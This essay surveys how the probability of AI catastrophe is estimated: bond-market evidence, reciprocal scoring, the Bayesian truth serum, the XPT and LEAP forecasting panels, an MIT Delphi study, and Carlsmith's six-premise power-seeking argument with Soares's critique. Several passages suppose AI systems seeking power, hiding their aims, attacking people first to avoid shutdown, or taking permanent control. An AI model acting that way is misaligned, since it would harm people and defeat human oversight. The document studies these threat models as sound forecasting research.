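High interest rates would be ambiguous too. With γ = 2, half a point of extra expected growth raises the rate as much as a one-point annual chance of extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes another cause, which doesn't require anyone to fear extinction. If people's share of AI labour will depend on their wealth when transformative AI arrives, they compete for wealth beforehand. In the model, this can push one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent otherwise.

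Critics also doubt that faster growth must raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brings products that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the original argument into a working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and later found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates. That supports the growth half of the theory, but no similar comparison exists for extinction, because no country's investors have ever clearly expected it.

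*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US bond yields changed around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The simple theory predicts that yields would have risen if faster progress had made investors more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of enormous growth.

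Taken literally, their model implies that an average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. That outcome could be extinction or limitless abundance, which the first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), calls "doom" and "bliss". It shows that both have the same effect on asset prices, since money is useless after either.

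I doubt the literal reading. Thirty falls of 0.098 points add up to almost 3 points, so unless the perceived chance rose again between releases, investors must have initially put the annual chance of doom or bliss at about 3 percent or more. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds moved relative to each other, which a change in the chance of an extreme outcome can't explain by itself. They list other possible causes, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save a lot, or making government debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Dan Björkegren's follow-up to an earlier version of their paper, found that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept to themselves but rose around the release of models that anyone could download.

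In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, recorded March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates. One reason fear of extinction might not show up in rates is that it's hard to profit from. An investor who bets on higher rates makes money only if other investors become afraid while there is still time to spend it. If they never do, she can lose the bet even if she is right about extinction.

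### Paying people to predict one another

Since nobody can wait for the outcome, some researchers instead reward forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov, 2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary scoring, and *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone makes a forecast, and the organiser pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. She can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, so the money doesn't depend on humanity's survival.

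If you think the other team consists of careful people who have the same evidence as you and are trying to get the right answer, your best guess about their median is also your best guess about the truth. Paying you to predict their median then rewards an honest forecast, even though it may look like paying you to follow the crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

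Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on a Schelling point other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Only the third option remains if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the serious modelling and believe that everyone who does it will reach the same number.

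AI risk breaks that last condition, because people who have studied it for years still disagree widely. The 10 percent figure is also so famous that it could serve as a Schelling point. A forecaster paid to match a panel of AI researchers could look up the ESPAI median instead of making their own estimate.

The strength of the pull towards conformity can be calculated from the paper's model, in which a forecaster reports a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the others to say. Suppose she believes 40 percent, expects the other team's median to be 5 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She reports (40 + 3 × 5) / 4, or about 14 percent, and a larger prize would bring her even closer to 5. This problem doesn't arise under the model's assumption that her own evidence is also her best guide to what the others think, but someone who knows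 she holds a minority view can't assume that.

Private information causes a similar loss. A laboratory employee who has seen an alarming unpublished result scores better by ignoring it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. A large team is therefore likely to find an obscure foreign article, but much less likely to find a company secret.

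The researchers tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The questions had answers that month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. Participants were randomly divided into three groups. One group could win $100 for the best Brier scores, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The third could win $100 only by luck. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03).

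This is encouraging, but the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so the reciprocal group was trying to match a panel that had an ordinary incentive to be right. Neither group would have that incentive when forecasting extinction.

The second test was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill under each of 13 possible policies. The teams' rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. However, their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Assuming no new policy, their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the true figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but more than 316,000 Americans died in the first nine months. The teams may have been good at comparing policies, but their agreement didn't guarantee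 that their totals were right.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15 percent on average. This distortion is modest, but it could be much larger for AI risk, where people who disagree often know what the other side thinks.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that gives people with minority opinions a better reason to be honest. He called it the Bayesian truth serum, and it works as follows:

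1. Each person answers a question, for example whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 10 percent.
2. Each person also predicts what share of the group will give each answer.
3. The organiser compares the actual share for each answer with the group's average prediction (a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms).
4. Each person earns ln(actual share / average predicted share) for their answer, and a second score for the accuracy of their prediction.

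The second score is the sum, over all answers, of the actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share). It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

An answer therefore earns the most when it is more common than people expected, even if only a minority gives it. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers say yes. Those 40 predicted that 45 percent would say yes, and the other 60 predicted 25 percent.

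| | Researchers who say yes | Researchers who say no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Group's average prediction for this answer | 31.6% | 66.2% |
| Score for the answer | +0.23 | −0.10 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.23 | −0.15 |

Those who said no lost, but before seeing the results they had good reason to be honest. Each of them expected 75 percent to say no and could assume that people on the other side would predict a lower share, so each expected "no" to be more common than the group as a whole predicted. The proof depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. It also assumes a large group whose members share the same prior beliefs.

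The pattern could easily disappear among AI researchers, because ESPAI's published results show that 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. If everyone in a new survey predicted 51 percent and the result was 51 percent, both answers would earn ln(1) = 0, and lying wouldn't lower anyone's score. According to Karger and colleagues, a large study by Morgan Frank and others found that the method makes people more honest in online surveys, but honest respondents can still all be wrong about AI.

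### Predicted opinions and probabilities

It is easy to mistake a forecast of what other people will say for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2025 report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, then asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

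The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to choose the rapid scenario can be very different from the forecaster's own probability of rapid progress. One panellist might be almost certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that the whole panel chooses the rapid scenario, and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. Both expect 23 percent of the panel to choose it on average, but the first panellist's probability of rapid progress is close to zero and the second's is 23 percent.

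After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from those answers. To get them, the institute would have to ask, for example, how likely it is that more than half of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

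## What do forecasting tournaments and expert panels find?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction to lead both groups to the same good answers. The participants argued for months but hardly changed their minds.

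### How the XPT worked

Philip Tetlock's research team recruited partly through a public notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, in which it asked applicants about their views on existential risk. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

The experts were therefore volunteers, not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to AI risk. Only 9 percent of the superforecasters had. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been more interested in existential risk than most experts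 who study it.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the first three of the tournament's four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts did so with other experts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts.
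4. The teams exchanged their work with other teams, and everyone made a final forecast.

Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments. FRI gave prizes for reasoning that helped other people forecast better, and it used reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030. Participants therefore had much more time and motivation to think than survey respondents do. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single question about pandemics.

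### What superforecasters and AI experts expected

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2.13 percent, and the AI experts' was 12 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI experts. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so recruiting a few different experts could have noticeably changed their median.

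The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight for extinction by 2100 but by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was one in a million, and the experts' was one in 5,000. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the 2030 gap, because people are bad at expressing very small probabilities, as the college graduates' answers showed.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 percent versus 2.13 percent). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

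Much of the teams' debate was about whether AI could kill nearly everyone. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions who live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might attack first to stop people from shutting it down. They added that it could use an engineered pathogen, or improve itself until it found another method, and that it might need to succeed only once.

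The argument about remote places matters a lot for extinction if 5,000 survivors are enough to prevent it, but much less for severe disempowerment, since AI systems could take permanent control without finding every isolated village. Neither XPT question covers disempowerment, so someone certain that AI would take over but keep everyone alive could have answered zero to both. So the XPT's 0.38 and 3 percent don't contradict the medians of 5 to 10 percent in ESPAI, which asked about extinction and disempowerment together.

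The superforecasters and experts seem to have disagreed mostly about how dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be, and less about whether it would arrive this century. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world just as deeply. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent, up from 0.225 percent for AI extinction among the same people. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. The gap between the groups narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold.

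This comparison is shaky because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. The median superforecaster in the main tournament had already put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent, without assuming AGI. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from the change in the question.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, lower than the superforecasters' median, but this group was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. Their advantage is therefore weak evidence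 that they can predict what AI will do.

The superforecasters still made AI a priority despite their low probabilities. FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, and both gave AI the largest share. The only exception was the superforecasters' post-tournament answer to a third question, about dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. They put nuclear risk first and AI second.

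### Months of discussion with little effect

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, since each side had months to learn what the other knew. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where the outcome could not embarrass them soon.

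In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. The overestimate does suggest a bias. But the difference between their near and distant forecasts can also be explained without bias, since someone who thinks that today's systems are harmless and that much more powerful ones will be deadly should make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100.

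The tournament's format may partly explain why the disagreement persisted. Commenting on FRI's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it came, on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine the disagreements properly, and doubted that written comments were enough. So the XPT is good evidence that a long online discussion doesn't settle the question, but much weaker evidence that no other method could.

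A reader also can't choose between the two groups by their accuracy since the tournament. They were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### The LEAP panel in 2026

The XPT participants made their final forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI's repeated survey, LEAP, is more recent and much larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

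The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave of questions, which covered major risks and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent.

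Fifty deaths is a low threshold that a single airliner crash could pass. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, although in the XPT they had thought catastrophe far less likely than the experts did. Someone can expect AI to cause serious accidents and still doubt that it will kill a large share of humanity.

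Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031 and an even chance that it will come by 2035. For an expert who holds both median views, the chance of an event by 2031 is:

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16 percent

LEAP also asked forecasters about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI. It defined this as the XPT did, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but asked forecasters to assume a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

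If progress is slow, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If it is rapid, the figure was 10 percent. Neither figure is the experts' overall estimate. To get one, a reader has to supply a probability for each scenario. Someone who gives 80 percent to the slow scenario and 20 percent to the rapid one, ignoring anything in between, gets:

0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 10 = 3.6 percent

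The fivefold difference between the scenarios also isn't due entirely to faster progress, because an expert who imagines rapid progress may also imagine a race between countries or weak regulation, and those could raise the risk by themselves. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed on one direct effect of faster progress, that it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

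The XPT's AI experts gave a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower chance even when they did assume it. The difference probably has more to do with who answered than with what happened between 2022 and 2026, so it doesn't show that experts became less worried. FRI drew the XPT's small group of AI experts from volunteers for a tournament on existential risk, while LEAP recruited a much larger panel to forecast many other effects of AI.

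The median LEAP expert also put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if AI progress is rapid. FRI calculated the share of the risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress.

Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, covered benefits and produced no new estimates of catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. This is compatible with a 10 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, because each expert gave a central guess for life expectancy, and a catastrophe they think unlikely hardly affects that guess.

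### The Delphi method and the MIT study

XPT participants argued with one another in teams, whereas experts in a Delphi study usually never meet. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, normally without names, and each expert can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to back down and helps prevent a famous professor from dominating. But experts may still move towards the middle of the group's answers just to conform, and the resulting agreement can be mistaken for evidence.

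The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this method in three rounds in late 2025. Their panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The experts considered 24 areas of risk, from discrimination and fraud to cyberattacks and weapons. For each area, they estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

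They did this under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that under business as usual, 18 of the 24 areas had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five areas stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

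These figures are means, so a worried minority could account for much of them. A bigger problem is that an outcome could count as "catastrophic" even if nobody died and people remained fully in control of AI. On the severity scale that MIT FutureTech published, an outcome qualifies if it involves more than a million deaths, $100 billion of financial losses, a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state.

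A loss of $100 billion is plausible. LEAP's experts expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even with slow AI progress. Losses of $25 billion a year would total $125 billion in five years. AI would cause only part of this, and the MIT experts may have pictured one large disaster instead of a running total. Still, an expert could reasonably give a 10 percent chance to a catastrophic level of fraud without thinking about human extinction. The same is true of inequality and unemployment, one of the five areas where the estimate stayed above 10 percent with mitigations.

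Severe disempowerment would almost certainly count as a catastrophe on the MIT scale, but most catastrophes on that scale would not be severe disempowerment. Suppose an expert gives 10 percent to a catastrophe in some area and thinks that one such catastrophe in a hundred would permanently take control from humanity. Then:

chance of disempowerment through that area = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

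Another expert might think half of these catastrophes would end that way, and get 5 percent. The study's 10 percent is compatible with both estimates. It also covers only five years, so either expert could give a probability above 10 percent for the period to 2100.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) blurred this distinction. It gave a one in five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". A reader could easily take this to mean a 20 percent chance that millions die. The University of Queensland (2026) was more careful, listing deaths, financial losses and the global collapse of democracy as alternatives.

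The MIT results are hard to reconcile with LEAP's even after allowing for the definition. If each of 18 areas had an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. The areas aren't independent, because one cyberattack could count under several headings, so the combined chance could be much lower. But LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2031 at only about 16 percent. The MIT panel may have been thinking mostly of damage to democracy, rights and privacy, which LEAP's question left out. Or perhaps its members were more pessimistic, or didn't apply the $100 billion threshold when they chose "catastrophic".

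The MIT study's figures in the table are means, and all the others are medians. Its deadline is late 2030.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | XPT superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | XPT AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | XPT superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
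| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | XPT AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, if progress is slow | LEAP experts | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, if progress is rapid | LEAP experts | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | LEAP experts | – | 62% | – |
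| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | LEAP superforecasters | – | 70% | – |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | LEAP public | – | 35% | – |
| Over a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable social harm, in each of 18 risk areas, with no new safeguards | MIT Delphi panel | at least 10% | – | – |

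## Can the number be built up from an argument?

People who answer a survey can give a probability of catastrophe without explaining where it came from. Another approach is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each one is, and multiply the estimates. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated a chance of about 5 percent that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results.

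This event doesn't require anyone to die, and it leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could do with power over people.

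Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
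| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had the most trouble with the third premise. Developers pick AI systems that score well on tests, but they neither directly control nor fully understand what those systems aim at, which makes unintended aims likely. But he also thought that training hard against any visible power-seeking might remove much of the problem, and that ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems before deployment.

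Carlsmith was more confident in the fourth premise because the second and third already describe a world in which people are tempted to deploy unsafe systems. The fifth is a big further step, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control. A system that wanted more power would have to get computers, money, and either automated factories or human helpers while people were trying to stop it. He expected a disaster on this scale to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, though he wasn't confident that these would be enough.

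The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising the two 40 percent figures to 60 percent makes the product 11.6 percent, and lowering them to 20 percent makes it 1.3 percent. Someone could accept most of Carlsmith's reasoning and end up at either number. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, his results ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he wrote that his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

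In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10 percent. He didn't publish new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell exactly what changed his mind. A belief that advanced AI would come sooner can't fully explain the change, because even if the first premise were certain, the product would rise only to 7.9 percent. He must also have become more pessimistic about one of the later premises, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

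### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve agreed to have their reviews published. They included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, and their estimates ran from well below 1 percent to 77 percent. Some of this spread may come from reviewers interpreting the claims differently. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told reviewers that some of the claims were imprecise and that a loose sense of their views would do.

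The highest of these figures came from Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument that Carlsmith had put in an appendix.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
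| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Most of the gap comes from their views on the last step, whether people could stop unsafe systems after deploying them, and very little comes from their views on when AI will arrive.

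Soares thinks that an AI very good at scientific thinking could design microscopic machines, spread them into every human bloodstream and kill everyone at once. In his view, the main obstacle is working out the design, and a design that is 90 percent right doesn't give 90 percent of the power. So he expects AI systems to go from fairly harmless to unstoppable with little in between. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually pass through a long stage of working badly. The first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

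They therefore expect different things before 2070. Carlsmith's figures imply an 8.1 percent chance (13.5 × 0.6) that AI systems seeking power do a trillion dollars of damage but people stop them from taking over. That is higher than his probability of catastrophe. According to a summary in the comments on the review, Soares doesn't expect such an event, because an AI would need to be strong enough to do that much damage but too weak to win. He also doubts that people would respond well if it did happen, since COVID-19 didn't lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

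### Do long arguments give low answers?

Soares also objected to the method itself. The "multiple-stage fallacy" is Yudkowsky's name for the mistake of splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and concluding that the event is very unlikely. In his report, Carlsmith discusses three of the ways such reasoning can go wrong.

People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a catastrophe needs three separate failures of caution. You think there is a 50 percent chance that the world is careless, in which case each failure is 90 percent likely, and a 50 percent chance that it is careful, in which case each is 10 percent likely. Before you know anything else, each failure has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying gives 12.5 percent. But the first failure is evidence that the world is careless, so it raises the probability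 of the second to 82 percent, and the two together raise the probability of the third to 89 percent:

0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365, or about 36 percent

Someone who wrote down 50 percent for each step would be too low by a factor of almost three.

Carlsmith agreed this could happen but doubted the effect was so strong in his own argument. How hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious connection to how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. He thought a more likely link between the premises was whether Yudkowsky "is right about stuff" in general. If Yudkowsky was right about one premise, that would be a reason to trust him on the others.

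The number of steps can also affect the answer. Someone who has no idea and assigns 50 percent to every premise will get 12.5 percent from an argument with three premises and 1.6 percent from one with six. Carlsmith's three-premise version was meant as a check on this, and its result, 4.6 percent, is close to the original. The check is weak, though, because he had already worked out the longer version and deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the two.

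Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if some of the premises are false. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. If the probabilities are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two to account for this. Soares thought his own 77 percent was probably too low for the same reason, and because he had not fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy.

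Carlsmith answered the general objection by pointing out that some events do require many things to happen. Being struck by lightning while winning the lottery is unlikely however you describe it. If you forecast the conclusion directly, you may forget how many conditions it has.

Soares suggested testing the argument by reversing it and listing what humanity needs to survive, such as enough time and a research community that can solve the problem. If there are three requirements and each has a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival is only 12.5 percent. Someone who assigns 50 percent to everything can therefore get a 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe from a list of three requirements for catastrophe, and an 87.5 percent chance from a list of three requirements for survival. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether humanity needs everything on the survival list. People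 might survive with little time, for example, if the technical problem turned out to be easy.

He had tried a milder reversal himself, restating each premise as a claim that things will go well, because he worried that people feel they ought to be sceptical and so give low probabilities to whatever claim is in front of them. A reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly pointed out that a 5 percent estimate means about 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Some people who are comfortable saying "5 percent" might hesitate to claim that much confidence.

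### Do vivid stories give high answers?

A detailed story can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is. A story in which an AI hides its aims, breaks into a laboratory's computers and takes over by releasing a virus may feel more convincing than the bare claim that an AI takes over, although it can't be more probable.

Splitting an event into parts can raise or lower people's estimates of its probability, depending partly on how the parts fit together. If the event needs all the parts, as in Carlsmith's argument, each added part tends to lower the estimate because it brings in another number below 1 to multiply by. If any one part is enough, naming the parts tends to raise the total, as it did when the Stanford students estimated causes of death. An author with the same beliefs as Carlsmith who listed ten separate ways for AI to take over could easily get a much higher figure.

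Carlsmith had two doubts of this kind about his own estimate. The whole scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it. He didn't think forecasting was hopeless, since people can predict some things decades ahead, such as a hotter climate. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities but admitted he could do so only roughly.

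Nobody has measured how large these biases are for AI risk, so the fact that a long argument can give too low an answer doesn't show that 5 percent is too low. Nor do Carlsmith's worries about his social circle show that it is too high.

### Ranges for every premise

Carlsmith's calculation uses a single number for each premise, but he was very unsure about some of them. One can instead give each premise a range of possible values. Suppose a catastrophe needs two things, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely combinations:

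| First step | Second step | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean risk is 25 percent, the same as if you had used 50 percent for both steps. But in three of the four cases the risk is 9 percent or less, because a single low number is enough to make the product small. Most of the mean comes from the one very dangerous case.

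In 2022, a health economist who entered an essay contest on AI risk applied this idea to Carlsmith's argument. The economist asked 42 people from online forums on AI risk and related subjects for the probability of each step, changing the question to cover any future date and to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence. For each step, a computer picked one of the answers at random, then multiplied the picks together. It repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or higher. The mean was 9.6 percent, but the essay's headline figure was 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the odds.

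Critics objected to that headline figure. The ordinary mean is the right number to use for a bet or a decision. Suppose you win a game only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2 percent or a 98 percent chance of heads, with both equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, which averages 25. If you would gain $80 by winning and lose $20 otherwise, the game is worth playing, because you would gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives only about 9 percent, which would lead you to turn down the bet.

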